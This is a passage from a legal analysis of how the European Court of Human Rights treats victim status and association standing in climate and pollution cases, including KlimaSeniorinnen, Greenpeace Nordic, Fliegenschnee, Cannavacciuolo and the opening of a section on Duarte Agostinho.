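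By then the Court had refused victim status to 25 people in seven climate cases, including the four Swiss women and Carême. In *Collective Action in Human Rights Climate Claims*, Peters (2026) attributes the growing number of inadmissible cases largely to the Court's restrictive interpretation of the victim requirement. *High Thresholds and Wide Margins* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) assesses the Austrian case differently, saying that the judges demanded no more than they had before.

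The second view is more convincing on *Fliegenschnee*. A man in his eighties who has had a heart attack might pass the test, but this applicant sent the Court no proof of his illness. The farmer's separate complaint about her property had the same weakness. The judges referred there to their ordinary test for potential victims, and she could not satisfy that either. Most of the people in the table would probably have lost even under a much less strict test.

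The applicants could not have known exactly what to prove. Uricchio and De Conto applied in March 2021, and even the Austrian application, from November 2023, came five months before the Court announced the test. But older environmental cases had already required some proof of a personal effect, and a doctor's letter was an obvious precaution. The rulings against them therefore show little about how high the threshold is. The Swiss women's case is better evidence, because three of them had medical records of harm from heat and still failed to qualify as victims.

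### Medical proof and personal adaptation

In practice, individuals now have to meet two demands, one of which is medical proof. According to the ECHR Blog (2025), the Court now expects medical evidence of how severely the applicant is affected, as well as evidence connecting the state's emissions with climate change and climate change with general risks. A diagnosis alone is not enough. De Conto had medical reports, but they did not connect her conditions with the climate. Molinari had a certificate that made the connection, but the judges still thought that her illness was manageable.

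The Court has not ruled out that mental illness could make someone a climate victim. In *Greenpeace Nordic* it noted that the young applicants had no certificates confirming climate anxiety or its severity, which suggests that a well-documented case might count. But given its warning in *Carême*, the Court would presumably require a condition much more serious than ordinary worry.

Medical proof is best suited to harm that has already begun. A danger that will be worst in 2050 does not show up in a healthy person's medical records today. The young woman in *Fliegenschnee* argued that she would live through more of the warming than older people would. The Court answered that even members of a group especially susceptible to climate change must show particularly severe harm to themselves, which a healthy young person can hardly do, however bad the forecasts are.

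Adaptation must also be unable to solve the applicant's problem. The Court's first wording of the second condition referred to the absence of "any reasonable measures to reduce harm" without saying who should take them. When the judges applied it to the Swiss women, they included measures the women could take themselves. The Court used the same reasoning in *Engels* and *Greenpeace Nordic*, and Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, treats it as part of a settled approach.

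Columbia Law School's *The ECtHR's Climate Jurisprudence in 2025* reports an objection by a commentator, Rundel, that weighing applicants' ability to protect themselves risks shifting the burden from the state to the individual. The Swiss women complained that their government was not cutting emissions fast enough, and part of the answer was that they could protect themselves from the results. The Court has not explained what it is reasonable to expect people to do. An air conditioner costs money, and a person who stays indoors all summer loses much of her social life. Budry told the judges that she could not afford long holidays in a hotel with a swimming pool. The approach also makes it harder to be a victim in a rich country with good hospitals and cool public buildings, even if that country has emitted far more than a poor one.

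The Court has some reason to require *individual* need. If a fan or a sea wall would remove the danger to a particular applicant, she does not urgently need an international court to protect her, and the rest of her complaint is mostly about general policy. The requirement works well when an applicant wants the state to build the sea wall, but it fits badly when she wants lower emissions, because no state can cut emissions for one person's benefit alone.

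### The contrast with pollution cases

Before *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court of Human Rights had been less demanding with people who lived near a source of pollution or danger. In *Hardy and Maile v. the United Kingdom*, about liquefied natural gas terminals in a Welsh harbour, Article 8 applied because of dangers to which the applicants could be exposed. In *Jugheli and Others v. Georgia*, it was enough that polluted air could have made the applicants more vulnerable to illness, even though it had caused them no measurable damage. The Court recalled both cases in *KlimaSeniorinnen* and acknowledged that it is often impossible to measure what pollution does to one person and to separate this from the effects of age, occupation or lifestyle.

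The European Court of Human Rights ruled similarly in 2025 in *Cannavacciuolo*, a case about toxic waste around Naples. Blackstone Chambers, a group of London barristers, notes that scientific uncertainty about how the pollution had affected a particular applicant's health did not remove the state's duty to protect people. Uricchio lost her case that year because she could not prove a connection between her health and the climate.

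The judges treated climate change differently because the cases concerned omissions in general legislation, whose consequences reach far beyond any identifiable group. A solution also requires changes in law, taxation and investment across the whole economy, and any ruling has to address what a state should do next. These features added to the judges' fear that almost anyone could complain.

Geography explains much of the difference between pollution and climate cases. In a pollution case, judges can limit the number of victims by location. In *Cannavacciuolo*, the Court accepted only residents of specified administrative areas, so it relied on applicants' addresses where it now requires medical records in climate cases. Climate change has no such boundary, so it was reasonable for the Court to look for another way to limit the number of applicants.

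That explains why there is a limit, but not why it is so strict. Requiring only a doctor's certificate that heat was making an existing illness significantly worse would still have excluded the public at large, because most Europeans could not have produced one. Molinari probably could have. The judges also required a critical condition that no reasonable adaptation could relieve, which excluded people whose harm was already personal and documented. Strasbourg Observers (2025), a blog about the Court, calls the threshold "prohibitively high", which is fair on the evidence so far. The judges may have felt able to set it that high because the same judgment allowed associations to sue.

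### Müllner and Friends of the Earth

Mex Müllner, a former energy consultant from Lower Austria, has a much stronger case than any of the applicants in the table. He has multiple sclerosis and Uhthoff's syndrome, in which heat slows nerve signals to the muscles. Jezebel's *Can You Sue Your Nation for the Effects of Climate Change?* reports that he can no longer walk at 25°C, and that at a little over 29°C he is almost paralysed and needs a powered wheelchair.

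Muellner applied to the European Court of Human Rights in March 2021. In July 2024 the Court announced, in its *Notification to Government of the Muellner v. Austria application concerning the environment* (2024), that it had asked Austria to respond to his claim that the country had failed to cut its emissions effectively. According to Columbia Law School, the Court gave the case priority because the issues were important and urgent and his health was allegedly deteriorating. These steps show that the judges did not reject his application at once, but not that he qualifies as a victim. The case was still undecided in July 2026, and the Court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

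Verfassungsblog's *Key Implications of the Next ECHR Climate Case, Müllner v. Austria* (2026) describes the case as possibly the next major test for the European Court of Human Rights. Müllner should have little trouble with medical proof, since his symptoms vary with temperature. A ruling in his favour would not extend victim status to the whole population, because few people have a condition so closely tied to temperature.

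The adaptation part of the test could be harder for him to meet. Müllner and his wife live in a passive house, which they built to stay at about 20°C all year without air conditioning. Austria could argue that he has already adapted successfully. He could reply that a man who cannot leave his house on a warm day still needs protection. If the judges consider that degree of confinement reasonable, it is hard to imagine who could pass the test. If they do not, people like Volkoff Peschon, who spent the hottest days indoors, would have a better argument in future.

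Causation may also be a problem. Austria had days above 25°C long before greenhouse gases became a concern, and its emissions are a small share of the world's total. Mayer's objection, that one state's failure has only a slight and indirect effect on any one person, applies even to someone as ill as Müllner. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* the Court said that a legally relevant causal relationship *may* exist between a state's failures and harm to individuals, but it has never had to apply this to an individual who otherwise qualified as a victim.

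*Friends of the Earth and Others v. the United Kingdom*, filed in 2025, was pending in early 2026. According to Columbia Law School, the case involves the environmental organisation and two individuals. One of the individuals is a man with several disabilities and medical conditions that make him particularly vulnerable to heat, and he lives in a care home whose common areas get very hot. His situation would test what personal adaptation means for someone who does not control his building.

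The other man has already lost his home to coastal erosion, so he is not relying on a forecast for 2040 and, unlike Carême, can point to a particular house. The Court might therefore treat his complaint as one about a specific past loss and apply its ordinary rules instead of the high-intensity exposure test. He would still have to link the erosion to something the United Kingdom did or failed to do. The application also invokes the right to property, and the Court has not yet decided whether that right applies to climate change.

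## When an association may sue for the people at risk

In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Strasbourg Court refused to hear complaints from four older women but ruled in favour of the association they belonged to. Before that judgment, an association could rarely complain about a danger to other people's health or lives.

### The rule before 2024

The European Court of Human Rights did not accept associations as victims of harm that only human beings can suffer, such as illness or lost sleep. In *Asselbourg and Others v. Luxembourg* (1999), Greenpeace's Luxembourg branch complained about pollution from a steelworks close to its registered office. The Court held that having an office nearby did not entitle an organisation to rely on the right to respect for its "home". Greenpeace could represent its members or employees, but only as a lawyer represents clients, so the people it represented still had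 to be victims themselves.

An association could, however, be a victim of a breach of its own rights, such as the right to a fair hearing in a case it had brought. This helped the residents of Itoiz, a village in northern Spain that the government planned to flood for a dam. Opponents formed an association in 1988 and challenged the project in court. The Supreme Court cancelled part of it in 1997, which would have saved the village, but the regional parliament had by then changed the law on nature reserves. The Constitutional Court upheld the new law in 2000. The association and five residents complained to Strasbourg that they could not take part in the Constitutional Court proceedings.

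In *Gorraiz Lizarraga and Others v. Spain* (2004), Spain objected that the five residents had not been parties to the national case. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the association as a victim under Article 6 because it had been a party, and accepted the residents because the association had gone to court to defend their interests. The Court observed that when citizens face complex administrative decisions, an association is sometimes the only effective way they can defend themselves. Only the residents complained about the loss of their homes, and the ruling did not let the association make that complaint.

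Valentin Câmpeanu, a young Roma man with severe mental disabilities and HIV, spent his whole life in state care and died in a Romanian psychiatric hospital. He had no close relatives or legal guardian to complain for him. According to the judgment on BAILII, a free database of case law, monitors from a Romanian organisation, the Centre for Legal Resources, saw him briefly during a visit to the hospital. The organisation asked the authorities to transfer him and, after his death, spent four years seeking accountability in the Romanian courts, although he had never authorised it to act for him.

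In *Centre for Legal Resources on behalf of Valentin Câmpeanu v. Romania* (2014), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights rejected Romania's objection that the complaint was an *actio popularis* and found a violation of the right to life. It stressed the exceptional circumstances and the seriousness of the allegations, and it also took into account the Centre's work in the national courts. A year earlier, the Court had refused to hear an association's complaint about the deaths of fifteen children and young people in a Bulgarian care home, partly because the association had not gone to the national courts first.

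The European Court of Human Rights has since applied *Câmpeanu* to other people who could not complain for themselves. It let an organisation represent a man who had died in an ordinary prison, according to ESCR-Net's *Centre for Legal Resources on behalf of Valentin Câmpeanu v. Romania*. In 2020 the Court did the same for a disabled child in North Macedonia whose legal guardian was accused of failing to protect the child's interests.

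*Câmpeanu* is the closest precedent for an association that wants to bring a right-to-life claim for other people, but the organisation in that case acted for one named man after his death. Sefkow-Werner points out that he was indisputably a victim and that only practical obstacles had kept him from applying. The Swiss women did apply, but they did not legally qualify as victims.

### Why climate cases got a different rule

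One reason the European Court of Human Rights gave in *KlimaSeniorinnen* for letting associations sue was "intergenerational burden-sharing", meaning a fair division of the costs and harm between generations. It said that collective action may be one of the only ways people at a political disadvantage can be heard. It added that states must protect people within their jurisdiction whose rights may later suffer severe and irreversible harm, as well as those climate change already affects.

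The Court also regarded associations as the practical way to bring such cases, which are scientifically difficult and expensive. The Swiss association claimed more than 500,000 Swiss francs in costs and expenses, a sum few pensioners could have paid alone, and the Court awarded it 80,000 euros.

The judges found further support in the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives environmental organisations wide access to courts. Nearly all Council of Europe states have joined it, and the Court found in a survey that they generally allow qualifying associations to bring environmental cases. But the Court accepted that the treaty does not cover climate litigation, and in most states it found only that an association might, at least in theory, be able to bring a climate case. It also noted that the Aarhus Convention promotes public participation, whereas the European Convention protects individuals'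 rights, so it set its own conditions for when associations may sue.

### The three criteria

Under paragraph 502 of the judgment, an association that complains about a state's failure to protect people from climate change must satisfy three criteria:

1. It must be lawfully established in the country concerned or have standing to act there.
2. Its statutes must commit it to defending the human rights of its members or of other affected people in that country. Action against climate threats may be all or part of this purpose.
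3. It must be genuinely qualified and representative to act for members or others in the country who face specific threats or harm from climate change to their lives, health or well-being.

The judges consider why the association was founded, whether it is non-profit, what it does in the country, whom it represents and how openly it is run. They also ask whether hearing its case would serve "the proper administration of justice", which leaves them considerable discretion.

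The people the association represents do not have to be its members, and it does not have to show that they would themselves qualify as victims. This departs from *Asselbourg*, in which Greenpeace could act only for people who had valid complaints of their own.

Sefkow-Werner suggests that the Court may have created a "second degree" of victim status for people whose rights climate change affects but who can assert them only through an association. This group would be smaller than the general public but larger than the group of individual victims.

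### How the Swiss association qualified

The association had more than 2,000 members, all women living in Switzerland. Their average age was 73, and nearly 650 were 75 or older. Its statutes described it as a non-profit body that promoted effective climate protection on its members' behalf, including by going to court. The Swiss courts had examined only the four women's standing, so the European Court of Human Rights had no national findings about the association's legal status or activities. The Court still accepted, by sixteen votes to one, that the association met the criteria.

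The association's statutes also committed it to acting for the general public and future generations. The judges mentioned this but did not treat it as a problem, despite the bar on public-interest complaints. They were satisfied that the association also acted for people who could "arguably claim" to face specific threats, and they did not require proof about any particular member.

The Court said that the criteria for standing also determine whether Article 8 applies. Because the association met them, the judges could turn directly to whether Swiss climate policy was adequate.

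A claim under the right to life also requires a real and imminent risk to life. The Court accepted that a state's failure to act on climate change could create such a risk, particularly for older people, but found it "more questionable" whether Switzerland's failures had life-threatening consequences. It decided unanimously that it did not need to answer the question, since a state's duties under the two articles are very similar.

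Leaving the question open made little difference to the Swiss association, but it matters to anyone planning a right-to-life claim. The criteria mention threats to life and do not confine associations to Article 8, but the Court did not explain whose life must be at real and imminent risk when an association sues. The Court offered individual victims a shortcut based on reduced life expectancy. An association that names no victim cannot use it, and would presumably have to prove a real and imminent risk to the lives of the group it represents.

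### Why the women lost on access to a court

The association also won its complaint under Article 6 that the Swiss courts had refused to examine its case. Most of the Swiss action fell outside that article because the applicants wanted new legislation, but part of it concerned measures to meet a target already in Swiss law, a 20 per cent cut in emissions. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that this part concerned the rights to life and physical integrity in the Swiss Constitution.

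The outcome was not directly decisive for the women's rights, because carrying out the existing measures would not by itself have had sufficiently imminent and certain effects on any of them. The Court applied a less demanding test to the association, which in a collective dispute need only seek some correction of official failures that affect its members' rights. The Court also relaxed the requirement of imminent danger, which the neighbours of Swiss nuclear power stations had failed to meet. It said that if future harm is real and highly probable unless the authorities act, a court should not turn a case away only because the harm is not strictly imminent. The Court added that this applied particularly to cases brought by associations.

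All seventeen judges found a violation. The Swiss courts had not considered the association's standing or engaged seriously with its claim. They had also concluded, without properly examining the science, that there was still time to prevent critical warming.

Judge Tim Eicke, who cast the only vote against the association's standing under Article 8, thought the women, like the association, should have won under Article 6. He reasoned that if the association's dispute was directly linked to its members' rights, so was the women's, because they were members. The objection is strong, because a court order enforcing the emissions target would have had the same effect on each woman whoever had obtained it. The best answer, which the Court did not give, may be that cutting each member's risk of death by one in 2,000 changes little for any one woman but can be expected to save a life among 2,000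 women.

Wewerinke-Singh concludes that Article 6 now sets minimum requirements for access to a court, which can override overly restrictive national rules on standing. This is partly right, but states may still refuse to hear an *actio popularis* or a demand for new legislation. Switzerland was wrong to treat the whole claim as one of these without examining it. According to Sefkow-Werner, the Swiss government announced in August 2024 that it would not widen associations' access to the courts on climate matters.

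### Whether the association brought an *actio popularis*

Eicke thought the majority had created exactly what it said it wanted to avoid. He began with the text of Article 34, under which a non-governmental organisation may complain if it claims to be a victim itself. In his view, letting an association sue for others was making law instead of interpreting it. The wording supports him, but it was just as great an obstacle in *Câmpeanu*, which he accepted as a legitimate exception.

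Eicke's next premise was that the Court may make exceptions only where important rights would otherwise go unprotected. He might have accepted one if the majority had admitted that no individual was ever likely to qualify in a case about cutting emissions. Instead, the majority told the women that they had not proved enough, which implied that somebody else might succeed. Eicke called this "the worst of both worlds". Sefkow-Werner replies that ruling out all future individuals would have gone beyond the case before the Court. Eicke's objection is also weaker because every individual applicant up to the end of 2025 failed, so the gap in protection he wanted the majority to establish seems to exist in practice.

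Eicke argued that an association which may sue for non-members and people who are not victims is really suing for the public. The majority had itself said that climate change affects everyone to some degree. The usual reply is that the association represents identifiable people with rights of their own. Older women in Switzerland are a definable group who are especially vulnerable to heat, so a complaint on their behalf is not an objection to Swiss law in the abstract.

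That reply identifies a group but no particular person. Sefkow-Werner notes that the Court never specified whose Article 8 rights Switzerland had violated. Eicke is therefore right that the judges reviewed Swiss policy much as they would have in an *actio popularis*. But in a true *actio popularis* the complainant does not have to act for anyone in particular. The Court required a qualified association acting for people who faced specific threats, even if it did not check those threats person by person.

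Eicke's democratic objection is harder to answer. In June 2021 Swiss voters rejected a new law on carbon dioxide emissions, and he warned the Court against seeming to treat that vote as part of a human rights violation. The reply that rights exist to protect people from majorities is less convincing when an association also speaks for non-members, some of whom may have voted with the majority.

Eicke also foresaw a problem with exhaustion of domestic remedies. Where national law does not let associations sue, an association has no national remedy to exhaust and could go straight to Strasbourg, where the judges would have to assess technical evidence that no national court had examined. For comparison, he noted that a team of 21 experts had reviewed Switzerland's 2022 submission under the United Nations climate regime.

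The majority said that in such cases it may consider whether members or other affected people had access to a national court. Eicke pointed out that the Swiss women had no such access, and that the majority had counted this in the association's favour. His criticism is fair, but the majority's approach gives states a reason to open their own courts, because a state that shuts out both individuals and associations makes it more likely that the Strasbourg court will hear the association first.

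### Dependence on a free civil society

If individuals almost never qualify, their protection depends on whether a suitable organisation exists and is free to act. The criterion of lawful establishment gives governments some control over this. A hostile government could refuse to register its critics or cut off their funding. An unregistered organisation might still have standing to act in the country, but national law would usually decide that too.

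The European Court of Human Rights noted guidance on the Aarhus Convention under which states do not have absolute discretion over the requirements they set for environmental organisations. The Court would therefore probably not accept a registration rule designed to stop such organisations from suing. An organisation that a government had dissolved could also complain under Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of association. But it might spend years on that case before it could bring one about the danger.

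Even in a free country, organisations choose their causes and have limited money. A Council of Europe committee that inspects places of detention recorded 81 deaths in 2003 and 28 in the first five months of 2004 at the hospital where Câmpeanu died. His case reached Strasbourg because one organisation had sent monitors to the hospital. If no organisation takes up a danger, perhaps because only a few specialists understand it, there may be no qualified claimant, even if many lives are at risk.

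## How later climate and pollution cases treated associations

In 2025 the Strasbourg Court granted standing to two Norwegian environmental organisations under its new rule for associations, and doubted whether an Austrian one qualified. It denied standing to five Italian organisations because their case was about toxic waste, not climate change.

### Two Norwegian organisations and the Barents Sea

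In June 2016 Norway granted ten licences to look for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. Greenpeace Nordic and Young Friends of the Earth objected that the government had not assessed what burning the oil and gas would do to the climate, in Norway or abroad. Norwegian law lets an organisation sue in its own name on matters within its stated purposes, so the two groups could take the case as far as the Supreme Court, where they lost in December 2020. They and six young people then complained to the European Court of Human Rights.

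Young Friends of the Earth looks much like the Swiss association. It had 5,224 full members aged 13 to 25, many of them too young to vote, and told the Court it made up for their lack of a say in elections. Greenpeace Nordic has no members in the ordinary sense. It relies on supporters and donors, with 17,493 in Norway at the end of 2023, and says it acts for them and for others affected by climate change. Its statutes commit it to exposing environmental problems and promoting solutions, but the passage the judges quoted does not mention human rights.

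In *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* (28 October 2025, paras 308–312), the European Court of Human Rights granted both applicant organisations standing. The Norwegian government had called the complaint an *actio popularis*, pointing out that the organisations had spoken for the whole population in the national courts, with no individual claimants alongside them. The Court relied on their statutes and by-laws, their record in the Norwegian courts, their activities and the wide range of people they represented. It noted that they also acted for the general public and future generations, but did not count this against them. As in the Swiss case, the judges did not ask which people faced a specific threat.

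The judges read the criteria generously. An organisation must have the defence of human rights among its purposes, and they found that Greenpeace Nordic did, although the quoted parts of its statutes mention only the environment. They seem to have considered what the organisation does as well as how its statutes describe it.

The judgment also helps associations that want to act early. By the time the European Court of Human Rights ruled, the oil companies had given up all ten licences, and the government argued that the licences could no longer cause any emissions. The Court replied that nobody can extract oil in Norway without exploring first, and that the authorities had already licensed one of the abandoned areas again. It added, more generally, that people have a right to information about a planned activity so that they can assess and avoid the danger, and that this right would be of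 little use if it depended on whether the danger later materialised. An association can therefore complain about a faulty decision even when harm would require several further decisions.

The two organisations still lost. The judges agreed that the assessment made before the licences were granted was incomplete, but they were satisfied that Norway would assess the emissions before it approved any extraction. They examined the case only under Article 8, so they again did not say what an association must prove under the right to life.

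### The documents missing from the Austrian case

Three weeks later, a different panel of judges decided *Fliegenschnee and Others v. Austria*. The case began in May 2021, when the environmental organisation Global 2000 and three individuals asked an Austrian minister to ban the sale of fossil fuels from set dates, such as 2025 for solid fuels and 2040 for aviation fuel. They relied on a trade law that allows the minister to regulate dangerous products. The minister answered that the law did not let her order a change of energy supply, and the Austrian courts agreed.

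Global 2000, which has existed since 1982, is Austria's largest environmental organisation, according to Verfassungsblog. Austria officially recognises it as an environmental organisation. To qualify, an association must be non-profit, have environmental protection as its primary purpose, have pursued it for at least three years and have at least a hundred members.

In paragraph 32 of its decision, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that this recognition was in principle enough to show that Global 2000 was lawfully established and worked to protect the environment. But the Court could not tell whether Global 2000 also had the purpose of defending human rights, or whether it was representative of people who faced specific threats, because it had submitted neither its statutes nor detailed information about its members.

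The judges then left open whether Global 2000 had standing, because the complaint failed for other reasons. Article 8 does not entitle anyone to a particular measure from a particular minister under a law of the applicant's choice. Global 2000 had cited an official report that Austria would miss its 2030 target, but it had not explained why Austria's climate rules as a whole were inadequate. It also had not said that it had tried any other national remedy, or that none existed. Peters writes that the Court denied the organisation standing, but Climate Case Chart, a database of climate litigation, describes the point as unresolved, which is closer to paragraph 32.

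Still, Verfassungsblog finds it unclear why the Court was so restrictive with Global 2000 when it had just accepted an organisation without members in the Norway case. Global 2000 has members, and its official status implied that it had at least a hundred.

The most likely explanation is procedural. The Norwegian organisations exchanged written arguments with their government, in which they addressed each of the Swiss criteria and supplied figures. Global 2000 had applied before the criteria existed and had no chance to add to its file afterwards. ECHR Blog's *Learning from Inadmissibility* (2025) points out that the Court never sent the application to the Austrian government for a reply, so no such exchange took place. The judges could have asked for the organisation's statutes and a membership figure, although the complaint would still have failed.

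*Fliegenschnee* is therefore weak evidence that the Court has become stricter about what kind of association may sue, but it shows that national recognition alone is not enough. Global 2000 had relied on the Aarhus Convention, and Peters concludes that organisations recognised under that treaty must also meet the Strasbourg criteria. She adds that the Court developed those criteria in a case about inadequate legislation but applied them here to a complaint about a minister's refusal to act. On her reading, the Court means to use them in all climate cases.

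Pels makes a separate criticism of the doubt about Global 2000's purpose, asking in *Proving the Obvious* whether protecting the environment always benefits people too, since they depend on it to live. That is true in a general sense, but the criterion has some justification because the Convention protects people, and a society for protecting a rare orchid may do excellent environmental work without representing anyone whose health is in danger. After *Greenpeace Nordic*, though, the requirement should not be hard to meet for an organisation that explains how its work protects people.

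### What to send with the first application

An association cannot count on a second chance to prove its standing. Taken together, the two rulings suggest that a climate application should contain the following from the start:

- the association's statutes, with an explanation of how its purpose protects people's rights if the text mentions only the environment;
- proof that it is registered in the country or may bring cases there;
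- figures for its members, supporters or donors, and a description of the people it acts for and the specific threats they face;
- evidence of its non-profit status, how it is run and what it has done in the country;
- an account of the national remedies it tried, or of why there were none;
- an explanation of why the state's measures as a whole are inadequate, since the judges will not infer this from one critical report.

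A large organisation with lawyers can easily meet these requirements. A small group formed to address a new danger would find it harder to show a record of past work. But the Court did not set a minimum age or size, and the Swiss association was itself formed to campaign and litigate on the climate.

### Five associations from the Land of Fires

Associations that complain about a danger other than climate change face a much simpler obstacle. The leading ruling is the European Court of Human Rights' *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), which concerned the illegal dumping, burying and burning of waste in the Terra dei Fuochi (Land of Fires), an area between Naples and Caserta. Criminal groups buried hazardous waste from northern Italy in quarries and farmland there, and small companies and householders also dumped waste. A parliamentary inquiry reported in 1996 that the authorities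 had known about the dumping since at least 1988.

The case was an unusually pure example of state inaction. It concerned the authorities' failure to react to what others had done illegally, whereas earlier cases from the region concerned the authorities' own failure to collect and treat waste (ECHR Blog, *A Landmark Judgment*, 2025). Sefkow-Werner's *Individual vs. representative applications or environment vs. climate issues* (2025) describes a systematic failure by the government to control practices that endangered life. In its judgment of 30 January 2025, the Court unanimously found a violation of the right to life.

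Five local associations had complained alongside the individuals. Their founders, administrators and members all lived in affected municipalities. The associations had publicly denounced the dumping for years, lodged complaints with the authorities and joined criminal trials as civil parties. They accepted that the Convention excludes an *actio popularis* but argued that their complaint was not one. They also relied on *Câmpeanu*, in which the Court allowed an organisation to act for a dead man who had never authorised it.

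The European Court of Human Rights rejected the associations' complaints by six votes to one. The bench included Judge Eicke, who had dissented in the Swiss case. The Court first applied the old rule from *Asselbourg* that only human beings can lose their lives or fall ill, so the associations could not be victims themselves. It praised them as public watchdogs but held that this role did not make them victims.

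The Court then considered whether the associations could represent their members without written authority. It saw no reason why the members could not bring their own applications, since other residents had done so in the same case. Nobody had argued that the members were too vulnerable to apply, as Câmpeanu had been.

The only remaining basis for the associations' standing was *KlimaSeniorinnen*. In paragraphs 220 and 221 of the waste judgment, the Court said it had allowed associations to sue in that case because of considerations specific to climate change, which is a common concern of humankind and requires burdens to be shared fairly between generations. The waste case did not concern climate change, and the Court found no other "special considerations" that would justify an exception.

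The associations also complained that Italy had failed to warn people about the danger. The European Court of Human Rights held that only individuals can complain of a breach of the duty to warn people without being asked, which exists so that those living near a danger can decide how to protect themselves. An association may still be a victim in its own right if the state refuses its request for information the state already holds.

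The first of those situations lets associations bring limited claims to the Court about dangers of any kind. Peters notes that the Court has allowed environmental associations to rely on their own rights to information and to a fair hearing, including in a case brought by opponents of the French Melox plant, which makes nuclear fuel. An association can use these rights to obtain documents or a proper hearing, but not to have the Court decide whether the state is doing enough to keep people alive.

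Associations that had no right to bring the case may still help to carry out the judgment. The Court told Italy to draw up a comprehensive strategy in consultation with civil society, including relevant associations, and to set up an independent body, with members from outside the state authorities, to monitor progress.

### Who lived on the right side of the line

For individuals, the result depended largely on a list of municipalities that the dumping had affected. The Italian government issued the list in three directives between December 2013 and December 2015, naming first 57 municipalities, then another 31, then two more. It objected to applicants who lived elsewhere, or whose dead relatives had lived elsewhere.

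Some of those applicants lived in enclaves, unlisted municipalities surrounded by listed ones. They sent the Court a map and argued that smoke crosses municipal boundaries and that polluted soil contaminates water. One came from the coast below Vesuvius, where the state had classed several unlisted municipalities as sites in need of decontamination. An Italian Senate committee had said that the list was based on presumptions and did not prove that other places were clean.

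The European Court of Human Rights acknowledged these arguments but unanimously rejected the claims of nine applicants. It said the national authorities had the relevant evidence and were better placed to decide which municipalities to include, and that it did not have enough evidence of its own to conclude that the nine had lived in polluted places. Another nine applicants failed because they had applied too late, and seven won.

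People in the listed areas did not have to prove that the waste had made them ill. But the government whose inaction was at issue had drawn up the list, and so had decided who could complain. A state that fails to investigate a danger properly may also fail to list everyone the danger threatens. Later in the same judgment, the Court told Italy to keep updating its information on the affected areas, because investigators were still finding new dumps. A resident of an enclave outside the list could reasonably ask why the Court relied on it to exclude her when the information behind it was still incomplete.

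Both sides also cited *Cordella and Others v. Italy* (2019), an earlier case on pollution from a steelworks in Taranto. The government relied on it for the rule that pollution must harm the applicant's own private or family life. Addresses mattered so much under this rule because they were the simplest evidence that a regional problem had reached a particular person. Some of the applicants cited the same judgment to argue that no action in the Italian courts could produce an overall solution to the pollution. The Court dismissed Italy's objection that they had not exhausted their national remedies.

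Had the climate rule applied near Naples, an association might have spoken for the enclaves as well as for the listed municipalities.

### Whether climate change deserves a rule of its own

Judge Frédéric Krenc voted with the majority on the Italian associations but wrote separately to express "a certain bewilderment" about a rule that applied only to climate change. As he described it, the usual justification is that climate change concerns all of humankind and will affect future generations, whereas other environmental damage can be traced to a source and has victims whom a court can identify now. The Court had drawn a similar contrast in *KlimaSeniorinnen* between climate change and the "more linear and localised" problems of traditional environmental law.

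Peters doubts that the two can be separated in this way, because climate change is itself an environmental problem. The waste near Naples illustrates the difficulty. It was more local than climate change, but the path from source to harm was hardly linear. The waste came from many sources over several decades, much of it secretly. It spread through soil, water and smoke, and doctors could not say which cancers it had caused. Buried toxic waste also passes a burden to later generations.

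Darian Pavli, a judge of the Strasbourg Court, defends the climate rule differently in Verfassungsblog's *KlimaSeniorinnen and its Progeny* (2026). He suggests that the two kinds of standing may compensate for each other. The Court made it exceptionally hard for individuals to bring climate cases, so it needed another way to hear people with a real but less extreme grievance. On this view, the Italian associations did not need the exception, because the Court had applied a less demanding test to individuals, and seven individuals obtained a judgment that obliges Italy to protect everyone in the area.

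This is a better reason for the result in *Cannavacciuolo* than the special nature of climate change. But it does not support a rule confined to the climate, because other dangers may also leave individuals unable to qualify. Pavli compares the climate rule to class actions, in which many people who have each suffered a little can sue together, and notes that they are common in consumer, competition and data protection law. He also thinks fairness between generations need not be the only or even the main justification for the rule. He stresses how unusual climate change is and does not propose extending the rule, but most of what he says about widely spread harm would apply to any danger that causes it.

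A commentary on Strasbourg Observers describes the Italian judgment as a sign of growing "exceptionalism" about climate change. The Court's caution is understandable. If associations could represent people threatened by any environmental or technological danger, the Court would review many more national policies, and Eicke's objections in *KlimaSeniorinnen* would apply each time. That judgment was easier to accept because it appeared to be a single exception.

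The European Court of Human Rights' caseload supports a narrow standing rule less than one might expect. When the Court decided *Cannavacciuolo*, it had 36 other applications pending about the same waste, from about 4,700 people. It postponed for two years the applications that Italy had not yet been notified of, to give the country time to act. A single case by a qualified association could have raised the same general failure with far less paperwork, although it could not have settled what each resident was owed.

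The Court does not appear to have extended association standing to another hazard in 2026, or to have refused again to do so. In February, Verfassungsblog listed two more cases involving organisations as pending, *Ecodefense and Other NGOs v. Russia* and *The Norwegian Grandparents' Climate Campaign and Others v. Norway*. Both are about the climate, so they are more likely to clarify the criteria than to extend them to other hazards.

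For now, an association that complains about a danger to life other than climate change will probably lose on standing. It would have to persuade the Court that its case involved "special considerations" of its own, which *Cannavacciuolo* did not rule out. Its best argument would be that the Italian associations failed partly because their members could apply for themselves. That reasoning does not apply to a danger, such as one from advanced AI, that threatens a whole population without giving any individual an address, an illness or a place on an official list to support their own application. The Court could answer that the bar on an *actio popularis* is meant to exclude complaints on behalf of people whom nobody can identify.

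## Which state can be sued: Duarte Agostinho and the limits of jurisdiction

The associations that won in Strasbourg had each complained about the country in which they worked. In September 2020, six young people from Portugal instead complained about 33 states at once, arguing that greenhouse gases released in any of them endangered people in Portugal. In April 2024 the Grand Chamber held that only Portugal had jurisdiction over the six. It then rejected the complaint against Portugal too, because they had never gone to a Portuguese court.

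### Six applicants and 33 states

The six applicants were born between 1999 and 2012. Four came from the district of Leiria and two from the Lisbon area. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), the three Duarte Agostinho siblings decided to act after the forest fires of 2017. That summer's fires killed more than sixty people, all less than an hour's drive from the family's home, and fires in October killed about 45 more. Ash covered the family's garden, and smoke kept one of the boys out of school for several days, but nobody in the family was hurt. The applicants also said that heatwaves left them tired, short of sleep and unable to spend much time outdoors.

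The applicants named Portugal, the 26 other members of the European Union, Norway, Russia, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. They later dropped Ukraine because of the war. Russia left the Convention in September 2022 and took no further part in the case, but the Court could still examine what it had done before then.

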